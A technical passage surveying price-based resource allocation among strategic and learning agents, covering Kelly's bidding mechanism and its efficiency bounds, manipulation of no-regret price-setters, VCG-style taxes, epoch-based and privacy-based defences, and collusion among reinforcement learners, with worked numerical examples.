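| | Both price-taking | Agent 1 anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 0.67 |
| Use by agents 1 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 2.67 and 3.33 |
| Agent 1's utility minus payment | 8 | 10.67 |
| Agent 2's utility minus payment | 2 | 5.56 |
| Payments to the price-setter | 12 | 4 |
| Total utility | 22 | 20.22 |

Agent 1 gains 2.67 by using a third less. Agent 2 gains more, because it gets extra capacity at a lower price. The price-setter's revenue falls by 8, which is 1.78 more than the two agents gain together, so total utility falls by 1.78.

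The price converges and total use equals the capacity, so neither reveals that the allocation is wrong. The loop also becomes more stable, because agent 1 no longer reacts to the price. The loop gain falls from 2η to η, so a step of 1.1, which caused an endless cycle with two optimal responders, now leads to a steady price.

The price also becomes a poor guide to investment. If agent 1 still anticipates its effect on the price, adding a little capacity raises total utility by 1.56 per unit, more than twice the price. Planners who compared the price with the cost of new capacity, as in Amazon's warehouse study, would build too little.

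### Two anticipating agents, and many

If both agents anticipate their effect on the price, the outcome depends on how they can misstate their demand. Suppose each still cuts its use by 1 unit when the price rises by 1, but can understate how much its first unit is worth. At any positive price, at least one of them gains by understating a little more, so the price falls to zero and the price-setter receives nothing. Every division of the 6 units that gives agent 1 between 3 and 4 is a Nash equilibrium. Total utility is between 21 and 22, so two anticipating agents waste less utility than one does, because both understate their demand.

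The incentive weakens as the number of agents grows. Suppose there are N copies of each agent and the capacity is 6N. When one agent uses one more unit, the other 2N − 1 agents together need to give up one unit, so the price rises by 1/(2N − 1). The middle columns of the table describe a single copy of agent 1 that anticipates its effect on the price while all other agents take the price as given.

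| Copies of each agent | Use by the one anticipating agent | Its gain from anticipating | Price if all agents anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 0.02 | 1.84 |
| 50 | 3.96 | 0.0008 | 1.97 |

The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the number of agents, but only if the agents decide separately. An operator that ran all 50 copies of agent 1 for their combined benefit would face the two-agent problem on a larger scale and would cut each copy's use to 2.67 units.

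### Bidding for a share of the capacity

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, worked out how much utility can be lost when agents anticipate their effect on the price under a bidding mechanism proposed by Kelly. Each agent names a total payment wᵢ instead of a quantity. The price λ is the sum of the payments divided by the capacity, and each agent receives wᵢ/λ units. The mechanism therefore always allocates the whole capacity in proportion to the payments.

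If the agents take the price as given, Kelly's mechanism maximises total utility. In the running example, they would bid 8 and 4, so the price would be 12/6 = 2 and they would receive the usual 4 and 2 units.

A price-anticipating agent recognises that a higher bid also raises the price of the units it would have received anyway. The larger its share, the more this costs, so it stops bidding when

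marginal utility × (1 − xᵢ/C) = λ.

An agent with 1% of the capacity behaves almost like a price-taker, but an agent with half the capacity bids as if an extra unit were worth only half its true value. In the running example, the agents get 3.6 and 2.4 units at a price of 0.96, and total utility is 21.84.

Johari and Tsitsiklis assume that utilities are concave, strictly increasing and smooth, and that utility is nonnegative when an agent uses nothing. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium when there are at least two agents, a result they credit to Hajek and Gopalakrishnan. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that total utility at this equilibrium is at least three quarters of the maximum. A single agent would have no best bid, because any positive payment, however small, would buy the whole capacity.

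### Why the loss is at most a quarter

The proof replaces each agent's utility with a linear one whose slope is the agent's marginal utility at equilibrium. This does not move the equilibrium, because the condition above depends only on those slopes. Because the original utilities are concave, the replacement cannot improve the equilibrium relative to the optimum. The worst case must therefore have linear utilities.

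Now measure capacity and value so that the capacity is 1 and the agent with the highest value gets 1 per unit. The best allocation gives this agent everything, for a total utility of 1. If it receives only d at equilibrium, the condition sets the price at 1 − d. Every other agent that receives anything must value a unit at no less than the price, so total utility is at least

d + (1 − d)².

This is smallest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Even a market with a very large number of agents can come arbitrarily close to this figure if one of them is large. Suppose one agent values each unit at 1 and a great many tiny agents value each unit at about 1/2. The large agent takes only half the capacity, although a unit is worth about twice as much to it as to anyone else.

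Johari and Tsitsiklis extended the bound to networks where agents bid separately for every link. Hajek and Yang later showed that the loss can be arbitrarily high if each agent instead submits a single bid.

### Elastic supply and other price rules

Many systems can supply more at a higher cost. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, study the bidding mechanism with a price equal to the marginal cost of total use. They measure efficiency as total utility minus the cost of supply. If marginal cost is convex, strictly increasing and zero when nobody uses the resource, anticipation reduces efficiency by at most 6 − 4√2, or about 34%, of its maximum.

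The equilibrium condition becomes

marginal utility × (1 − β × agent's share of total use) = λ, with β = ε/(1 + ε),

where ε is the percentage rise in price when total use rises by 1%. Since β is below 1, an agent with a given share has less reason to hold back than under a fixed capacity. But holding back now also reduces total supply, so the system may fail to provide units that are worth more than they cost. For costs that follow a power of total use, a higher power brings supply closer to a fixed limit, and the worst-case loss approaches 25% again.

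These bounds depend on agents bidding payments. If agents choose quantities, as in the running example, each one stops when

marginal utility = λ + xᵢ × (rise in price per extra unit of total use).

With bids, an agent's share cannot exceed 1, which limits the distortion however steep the price is. With quantities, the last term has no such limit. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) proves that the loss is at most one third if marginal cost is a straight line, but notes that the loss can be arbitrarily high for other convex marginal costs.

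With a fixed capacity and the ordinary price rule, the agents can lose almost all of the achievable total utility. Suppose the capacity is 6 units, agent 1 values each unit at 100, and agent 2 values each unit at 1 but insists on 6 units at any price. Any use by agent 1 would exceed the capacity and make the price rise forever, so agent 1's best choice is to use nothing. Agent 2 gets all 6 units at a price of zero. Neither agent can gain by changing its quantity alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with a total utility of 6 instead of 600. The outcome is less plausible because agent 2 would not want to keep buying at prices above 1, but a bound that covers every Nash equilibrium has to include it.

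A different rule can also reduce the loss. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, have each agent submit one number θᵢ. Their mechanism divides the capacity as if the agent's utility were θᵢx^(1−α)/(1−α), and charges everyone the shadow price of that problem. Kelly's mechanism corresponds to α = 1. The guaranteed share of the best total utility is

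(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²,

which is 75% at α = 1, 89% at α = 0.25 and 94% at α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, the guarantee approaches 100%, while the mechanism itself approaches a first-price auction in which the highest bidders share the resource equally. In that auction, however, the best total utility can be n/2 times the equilibrium total for n agents. Two rules that look almost the same can therefore have very different worst cases.

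### How a learner comes to anticipate

An agent can learn to hold back without knowing the price rule or modelling other agents. It only has to compare payoffs that reflect how its own behaviour changes the price.

In a bidding mechanism, the price depends on the current bids, so an agent's payoff from even a single round includes the effect of its own bid on the price. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study repeated bidding under Kelly's mechanism with logarithmic utilities. They prove that bids converge to the price-anticipating equilibrium when all agents use gradient steps with suitably shrinking step sizes. Bids also converge to this equilibrium when every agent plays its best response to the others' previous bids, provided that the minimum bid is high enough. In their simulations, best-response bids settled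 within 15 rounds. When agents used different learning rules from one another, the bids sometimes failed to reach the equilibrium, although average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium values.

Caragiannis and colleagues tested learners that use Hedge (multiplicative weights) and found that the most any agent could gain by changing its bid approached zero. In one test, one of ten agents valued the resource at least nine times as highly as any other. Average total utility was 0.92 at α = 0.1 but only 0.50 under Kelly's mechanism, out of a maximum of about 0.95. Since 0.50 is well below three quarters of the maximum, the learners were probably far from equilibrium for much of the run, which makes the efficiency results harder to interpret.

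With the ordinary price rule, the price reacts only after the agents have acted. Suppose agent 1 uses 4 units at a price of 2, earning 8 per round, and then tries 3 units. Agent 2 responds optimally and η is 0.1. In the first round the price is still 2, so agent 1 earns only 7.5. If it stays at 3 units, the price falls towards 1, and its average payoff rises to 8.04 over 5 rounds and 9.18 over 20. A learner that judges the change after one round goes back to 4 units, but one that judges it over five rounds stays at 3.

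More generally, suppose agent 1 repeatedly tests small changes, holds each one for T rounds and keeps those that raise its average payoff. Let s be the share of the eventual price change that this average includes:

s = 1 − (1 − (1 − η)^T)/(ηT).

Agent 1 then settles at 8/(2 + s) units. The table uses η = 0.1.

| Rounds per test | s | Agent 1's use | Price | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
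| 5 | 0.18 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 21.89 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 3.12 | 1.12 | 21.23 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 2.76 | 0.76 | 20.46 |

The discount factor of a reinforcement learning agent has a similar effect. An agent with γ = 0.99 that tests lasting changes in its use would settle at 2.75 units, close to the result for 100 rounds. If it can also vary its use from one price update to the next, it can manipulate the price in other ways, which the next section covers.

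When the price adjusts more slowly, an agent's influence on it takes longer to appear. With η = 0.01, the learner that tests each change for 20 rounds would use 3.83 units instead of 3.12. Timescale separation can therefore keep learners with short horizons close to price-taking, but a long enough horizon still includes almost the whole price response.

What a learner discovers about its effect on the price also depends on how it explores. If agent 1 chooses between 3 and 4 units at random in every round, the lower price that follows a round at 3 units benefits whichever quantity it chooses next. The agent therefore cannot detect this benefit of lower use by comparing one-round payoffs. If it instead stays with each quantity for many rounds, even a simple average of its one-round payoffs will be higher for 3 units.

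A myopic learner can draw the opposite conclusion from the same prices and payoffs. Suppose agent 1 has been using 2.67 units at a price of 0.67 and earning 10.67 per round. A no-regret learner that evaluates other quantities at the recorded prices would calculate that 5.33 units could have earned 14.22. If it kept adjusting its use accordingly, the price would climb back to 2 and its payoff would fall to 8. Per round, the anticipating agent has a regret of 3.56 but earns 2.67 more than the no-regret learner.

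## Agents that learn to manipulate the price, and the mechanisms that resist them

An agent that varies its use from round to round can earn more than one that steadily holds back. Suppose agent 1 in the running example exploits the price rule, agent 2 responds optimally, and η is 0.9. While the price is 0, agent 1 uses 4 units, so total use is 8 and the price rises to 1.8. Agent 1 then cuts back to 1.8 units, total use falls to 4, and the price returns to 0. This cycle earns agent 1 an average of 10.97 per round, compared with 10.67 from its best steady quantity and 8 from treating the price as given.

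The result looks like the oscillation that too large a step causes, but the price would settle if agent 1 kept its use constant. Agent 1 no longer gains from the cycle when η is below 2/3, because a burst of use then keeps the price high for too long. A price that adjusts slowly therefore removes the reward for bursts, but not for steady restraint.

### Exploiting a price-setter that learns

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a player who knows its opponent is a no-regret learner can earn arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round, and that this holds against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is what the player would earn by publicly committing to the best possible strategy and letting the opponent respond optimally.

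The price rule is such a learner if it has a cap and suitably small steps. Suppose a single agent with utility 6x − x²/2 faces a capacity of 4. If it takes the price as given, it uses 4 units at a price of 2 and gets a utility of 8 after paying. If it instead commits to using slightly less than 4 units, the price-setter's best response is a price of 0, and the agent gets almost 16.

Deng and colleagues also identified three cases where the player cannot beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round:

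- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has no swap regret, which means that it could not have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it used it, for example by charging 3 every time it charged 2.

The theorems concern two players with finitely many actions, but the two-action case also fits a single agent facing a single price. Both sides' payoffs are linear in the price, so any price between 0 and the cap is equivalent to a random choice between the two. If the price-setter keeps its regret low, the agent cannot earn more by timing its use than by committing to a strategy. The bursts benefited the agent in the running example because a constant step of 0.9 does not keep regret low. The price-setter lost 1.8 per round during the cycle, measured by price times excess use, while any constant price would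 have earned it 0.

This protection may disappear with several resources, because the price-setter then has more than two extreme combinations of prices. Deng and colleagues showed that in some games with three or more actions, a player can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a mean-based learner, which favours whichever action has performed best so far. Multiplicative weights is one such learner. A price-setter with no swap regret would keep agents from earning more than the Stackelberg value, but they could still gain by consistently holding back demand.

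Finding the best manipulation can be very hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions against a known mean-based learner. But this result covers only the worst case, and an agent can profit from a simple manipulation without finding the best one.

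A manipulator may also face several learners at once, such as a price-setter and agent 2. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the manipulator earns less than the Stackelberg value. The manipulator can still secure a weaker benchmark, the payoff it would get if the learners responded to its commitment with a correlated equilibrium.

A fixed allowance can remove the motive to hold the price down. Suppose agent 1 pays only for its use above 4 units and receives the price for each of those 4 units it leaves unused. Its payoff in the original example becomes 6x − x²/2 − (x − 2)(x − 4), which is largest at 4 units, the efficient quantity. But the price-setter would have to know that quantity in advance. With an allowance of 2 units, agent 1 would still limit its use to 3.33 units, and with an allowance of 5 it would use 4.33 units to push the price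 up.

### Taxes based on harm to others

Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, looked for payments that make agents want to carry out dual decomposition as instructed. They use the price only as a signal during the calculation, and charge each agent a tax equal to the utility that the others lose because of its presence. The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool for eliciting honest reports.

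In the running example, agent 2 would use 4 units if agent 1 were absent, for a utility of 8. With agent 1 present, agent 2 uses 2 units, for a utility of 6, so agent 1 pays the difference of 2. Agent 2 lowers agent 1's utility from 18 to 16, so agent 2 also pays 2. At the ordinary price, agent 1 would pay 8 and agent 2 would pay 4.

An agent's payoff now equals the total utility of all agents minus an amount it cannot influence, so its payoff is highest when the allocation maximizes total utility. If agent 1 limited itself to 2.67 units, its payoff would fall from 14 to 12.2.

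Tanaka and colleagues show that the tax charges for each unit the price that would clear the market if the agent stopped at that unit. For agent 1, this price is 0 for the first 2 units and then rises steadily to 2 at the fourth, for a total tax of 2. In a large market, one agent barely moves the price, so the tax is close to the ordinary payment. With 50 copies of each agent, a copy of agent 1 would pay 7.92 instead of 8.

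To calculate the taxes, the price-setter runs the price process once with all the agents and once more with each agent left out, or 101 times for 100 agents. Each run stops after finitely many rounds, so the taxes are approximate. Tanaka and colleagues prove asymptotic incentive compatibility, meaning that for any small amount ε, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating while the others follow instructions, provided the process runs for enough rounds. They also show that no essentially different tax can achieve exact compliance if agents may have any quadratic cost function.

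Following instructions is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other agents do. Suppose agent 2 responds to prices as if its first unit were worth 6 instead of 4, but reports its true utility when the price-setter calculates the taxes. If agent 1 follows instructions, each agent gets 3 units and total utility is 21. If agent 1 exaggerates by the same amount, it gets 4 units, agent 2 gets 2, and total utility is 22. Agent 1's payoff rises with total utility, so it gains by cheating to correct agent 2's cheating. Tanaka and colleagues give a similar example in which two agents have to agree on a common value.

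The mechanism in *Iterative Mechanisms for Electricity Markets* (Pu and Garcia, 2016) avoids the extra runs by charging agents as the calculation proceeds. In each iteration, buyers report how much a little more electricity is worth to them, and generators report what it would cost to supply. The market operator adjusts a tentative schedule and charges each participant for the effect of the adjustment on everyone else. The same reports determine both the schedule and the payments, so an agent cannot act on one utility function and report another.

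An activity rule also requires reports to be consistent over time. A buyer whose tentative allocation has grown must report a lower marginal value than before, and the operator removes any participant that breaks the rule. Pu and Garcia show that honest reporting is then approximately a dominant strategy. They propose the mechanism for times when a storm or plant outage gives a few participants unusual market power. In these cases, operators usually replace suspicious bids with their own cost estimates.

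In both mechanisms, nobody uses the resource until the calculation is complete. If the agents consume in every round while the price is still changing, a payment that makes honesty worthwhile within a round may not be enough to keep them honest.

### The direct and indirect effects of a misreport

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025, revised July 2026) studies this repeated case. In each round, a planner can give one indivisible resource, such as time on a graphics processor, to one of several agents. Each agent reports how much it values the resource in that round. Serving an agent also consumes publicly known amounts of energy, staff time or other inputs, each with a budget for the whole run.

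A standard price-based method subtracts the total price of the inputs each agent would use from that agent's reported value, then serves the agent with the highest result. It then updates each input's price in the usual way, using the per-round budget as the limit. If agents report honestly, this method stays within the budgets and nearly maximizes welfare, the total value the agents receive.

A false report directly affects who gets the resource in the current round. It also indirectly affects later prices, because a different winner consumes different inputs.

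A VCG-style payment removes the benefit of the direct effect. The winner pays for the inputs it consumes plus the second-highest price-adjusted report. This payment does not depend on the winner's own report, and an honest agent wins exactly when its value exceeds the payment. An agent that cares only about the current round therefore has no reason to lie.

The indirect effect remains. Suppose agents A and B draw on separate inputs, each budgeted for use in half the rounds. Both inputs are priced at 0.2, A values the resource at 0.6 and B values it at 0.5. If A reports its value honestly, it wins, pays 0.5 and gains 0.1. With a price step of 0.1, the price of A's input then rises to 0.25 and the price of B's falls to 0.15.

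If A reports 0.4 instead, B wins and each price moves in the opposite direction. A loses 0.1, but as long as the lie doesn't change who wins later, A pays 0.2 less each time it wins than if it had reported truthfully, so even one such win can make the lie worthwhile.

### Frozen prices and random offers

Dai and colleagues address the indirect effect with two additions to the payments. The first divides the run into epochs and keeps prices constant within each one. A lie can then affect prices only from the next epoch onwards, and agents who discount the future care less about gains that come later.

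The second part is random exploration. About once per epoch, the planner ignores the usual rule and offers the resource to a random agent at a random price between 0 and 1. The agent gets it if its report is at least that high. An agent that overstates its value by δ has a chance δ of receiving an offer between its value and its report, and then overpays by δ/2 on average. Understating costs just as much in missed bargains. With K agents and epochs of E rounds, the expected loss from a misreport of size δ is therefore at least

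δ² / (2KE) per round.

With r rounds left in the epoch and a discount factor of γ, an agent gains at most γʳ/(1 − γ) from influencing later prices. This bound shrinks exponentially as r grows, so in a long epoch, large misreports can benefit an agent only near the end. Dai and colleagues prove that the mechanism has an equilibrium in which agents report almost honestly in almost all rounds. The planner also refuses any allocation that could exceed a budget, so every budget limit holds with certainty.

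Freezing prices within each epoch slows the planner's learning. Using fewer epochs reduces the number of epoch endings at which agents may lie, but it also gives the planner fewer chances to correct its prices. The best balance gives a welfare loss of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A second version of the mechanism reduces the loss to order √T by predicting consumption. Since past reports were nearly honest, the planner can replay them at a candidate price to estimate what the agents would consume. Because the best price and the prediction depend on each other, the planner looks for a price that is consistent with the consumption predicted at that price. Over a million rounds, the order of the loss falls from 10,000 to 1,000. No method can improve on order √T in general when the planner doesn't know the distributions of values and consumption, even if every agent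 is honest.

### Experiments with Q-learning agents

Dai and colleagues tested the first version on agents that use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run payoff of each action. Each agent used a small neural network and observed its own value, the current prices and how much of the run had passed. The agents had a discount factor of 0.9 and trained on the same 1,000-round game for 1,000 episodes. For comparison, the agents also trained against two standard methods.

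The table shows welfare as a share of the best possible, followed by the rank correlation between the agents' values and their reports. For the standard methods, it gives the better of the two results on each measure.

| Setting | Welfare, standard | Welfare, resistant | Correlation, standard | Correlation, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online packing | 67.8% | 85.0% | 0.058 | 0.754 |
| Random availability | 59.0% | 85.5% | 0.253 | 0.808 |
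| Fairness constraint | 82.0% | 89.3% | 0.037 | 0.341 |
| Correlated value and cost | 53.0% | 81.3% | −0.090 | 0.691 |
| Several units per round | 69.8% | 88.9% | 0.402 | 0.699 |

In online packing, where every allocation uses several scarce inputs at once, the agents' reports under the standard methods contained almost no information about their values.

The comparison does not isolate price manipulation, because the standard methods charge the agents nothing, so agents can exaggerate freely even if they ignore later prices. Another experiment in the fairness setting separates the parts of the mechanism. There, one agent uses one input and all the others share a second, so a lie by either side moves the relative price in a predictable direction.

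| Mechanism | Welfare | Correlation | Rounds with the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, better of two | 82.0% | 0.037 | 35.3% |
| Payments only | 92.6% | 0.304 | 45.9% |
| Payments and epochs | 90.7% | 0.320 | About 53.5% |
| Payments, epochs and exploration | 89.3% | 0.341 | 53.5% |

In this setting, payments alone gave the highest welfare over 1,000 rounds. Each part added to defend against the indirect effect made reports slightly more honest but lowered welfare. Dai and colleagues find this unsurprising, because frozen prices adjust slowly and exploration deliberately departs from the best allocation. The "right winner" is the agent with the highest true value after subtracting current prices, so choosing it more often does not guarantee higher welfare if those prices are out of date. They did not report the same breakdown for the other four settings.

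Compared with the first version, an approximation of the predictive one raised welfare by 2.4 to 4.0 percentage points in three of four settings, though in online packing each price update took 117 milliseconds instead of 0.85. In the fairness setting, it lowered welfare from 89.3% to 85.6%. A small price change there switches many allocations at once, so the program could not find a price that closely matched its own prediction.

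### How impatient the agents have to be

The theory requires every agent to discount future payoffs by some fixed factor below 1, though the planner does not need to know the factor. With a factor of 0.9 per round, an agent values a payoff 24 rounds away at 8% of its face value. If a company bids every five minutes, 24 rounds is two hours, and it is hard to believe the company would discount a payoff that much over two hours.

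More patient agents also require longer epochs. For a run of 1,000 rounds, the theorem for the first version uses epochs of 10 rounds. With five agents and a discount factor of 0.9, a misreport of 0.1 then loses the agent at least 0.0001 in expectation. The bound on the later gain falls below that loss only when at least about 110 rounds of the epoch remain, so the argument rules out no misreports in a 10-round epoch. It begins to restrict them once epochs last about 194 rounds, which takes a run of roughly 7 million rounds in the first version and about 38,000 in the second. At a discount factor of 0.99, epochs would need about 3,100 rounds. The real gain from a misreport is probably much smaller than the bound, so the mechanism may work in shorter runs, but the evidence for this comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

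The theorem also guarantees only that a nearly honest equilibrium exists. There may be others, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that learners will find the honest one. In the experiments, the correlation between the Q-learners' values and reports ranged from 0.34 to 0.81, so their reports were far from fully honest.

Other assumptions may matter less, since the mechanism beat the standard methods in two settings that violate them. In the random-availability setting, each available agent consumes exactly one unit of an input, but the theorem requires consumption to vary smoothly. In the other setting, agents with higher values also consume more, but the theorem requires value and consumption to be independent.

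### Limiting influence with noise

A price-setter can also limit manipulation by making prices depend very little on any one agent. Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal data, makes this precise. A random price path is ε-differentially private if one agent's behaviour can change the probability of any set of paths by a factor of at most e^ε. If payoffs cannot be negative, an agent can then raise its expected payoff by a factor of at most e^ε by influencing prices. At ε = 0.1, the gain is at most about 10.5%. Unlike the argument from epochs, this bound does not require agents to be impatient.

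The price-setter can achieve this by adding noise to total use before each price update. If no agent can use more than 6 units, Laplace noise with a scale of 6T/ε is enough for T updates. For 100 updates at ε = 0.1, the scale is 6,000 units. This is 2% of capacity if the running example is enlarged to 50,000 copies of each agent and a capacity of 300,000 units. In the original example, where capacity is 6 units, the same noise would make the price useless.

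The method therefore works best in large populations, where one agent already has little influence on the price. It still helps there because the bound covers every strategy, including those with complicated timing. It protects much less against groups, since ten agents acting together can change the probabilities by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

### When learners collude

Collusion can increase the gains from holding back. Suppose supply in the running example is elastic and the price is always a third of total use. The efficient outcome is still 4 and 2 units at a price of 2.

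| Outcome | Use by agents 1 and 2 | Price | Utility minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the price as given | 4 and 2 | 2 | 8.00 and 2.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.25 and 1.75 | 1.67 | 8.80 and 2.55 |
| Joint restraint | 3 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 9.00 and 2.63 |

Both agents prefer joint restraint to the Nash equilibrium, but restraint is not stable by itself. If agent 2 uses 1.5 units, agent 1 can raise its payoff to 9.08 by using 3.3 units. Restraint lasts only if using more brings a later punishment, so the agents' behaviour must depend on what happened before.

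Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, analyses when learners develop such behaviour. The agents are firms that choose how much to sell, so they sell less to raise the price rather than lower it, but the incentives are otherwise similar. Each firm learns a policy that maps what it observes to a quantity, without knowing its own payoff function or modelling its rivals. Possnig shows that the policies firms learn in the long run correspond to the stable resting points of a differential equation.

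The outcome depends on what the firms observe. If they see only the last price, and each price is a random draw that depends only on current quantities, they can learn the Nash equilibrium, depending on how strongly each firm's best response reacts to its rivals' quantities.

Possnig then constructs a richer signal with two values. Under certain conditions on payoffs, firms that respond to this signal never learn the Nash equilibrium, even if it is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game and firms that saw only the last price could learn it. With positive probability, they instead learn to sell little at one value of the signal and to punish one another with high quantities at the other. In a simulation, learners that started close to the Nash equilibrium ended up near the collusive one.

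There is some evidence of collusion outside simulations. Possnig cites a study by Assad and others in which profit margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% after enough stations had adopted pricing algorithms.

Hiding everything except the price may not prevent collusion under a shared limit. In Possnig's model, agents can learn nothing about earlier rounds from the last price except the quantities that produced it. A shadow price, however, accumulates past excess use, so agents that see it see a summary of the group's history. They could infer from a high price that someone has recently broken an agreement. Possnig's results do not show whether learners would use the price this way.

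Having many agents weakens individual manipulation but not necessarily collusion. For example, 50 copies of each of the two agents could share a capacity of 300, with the price starting at 0. If each copy of the first agent kept to 4 units and each copy of the second kept to 2, total use would equal the capacity and the price would never rise.

Taxes based on harm to others do not prevent joint manipulation either. In the running example, agents 1 and 2 could agree to pretend they want no more than 4 and 2 units. Neither would then appear to harm the other, so both taxes would be zero. Pu and Garcia try to make such agreements harder by telling each participant only the changes to its own schedule and payments.
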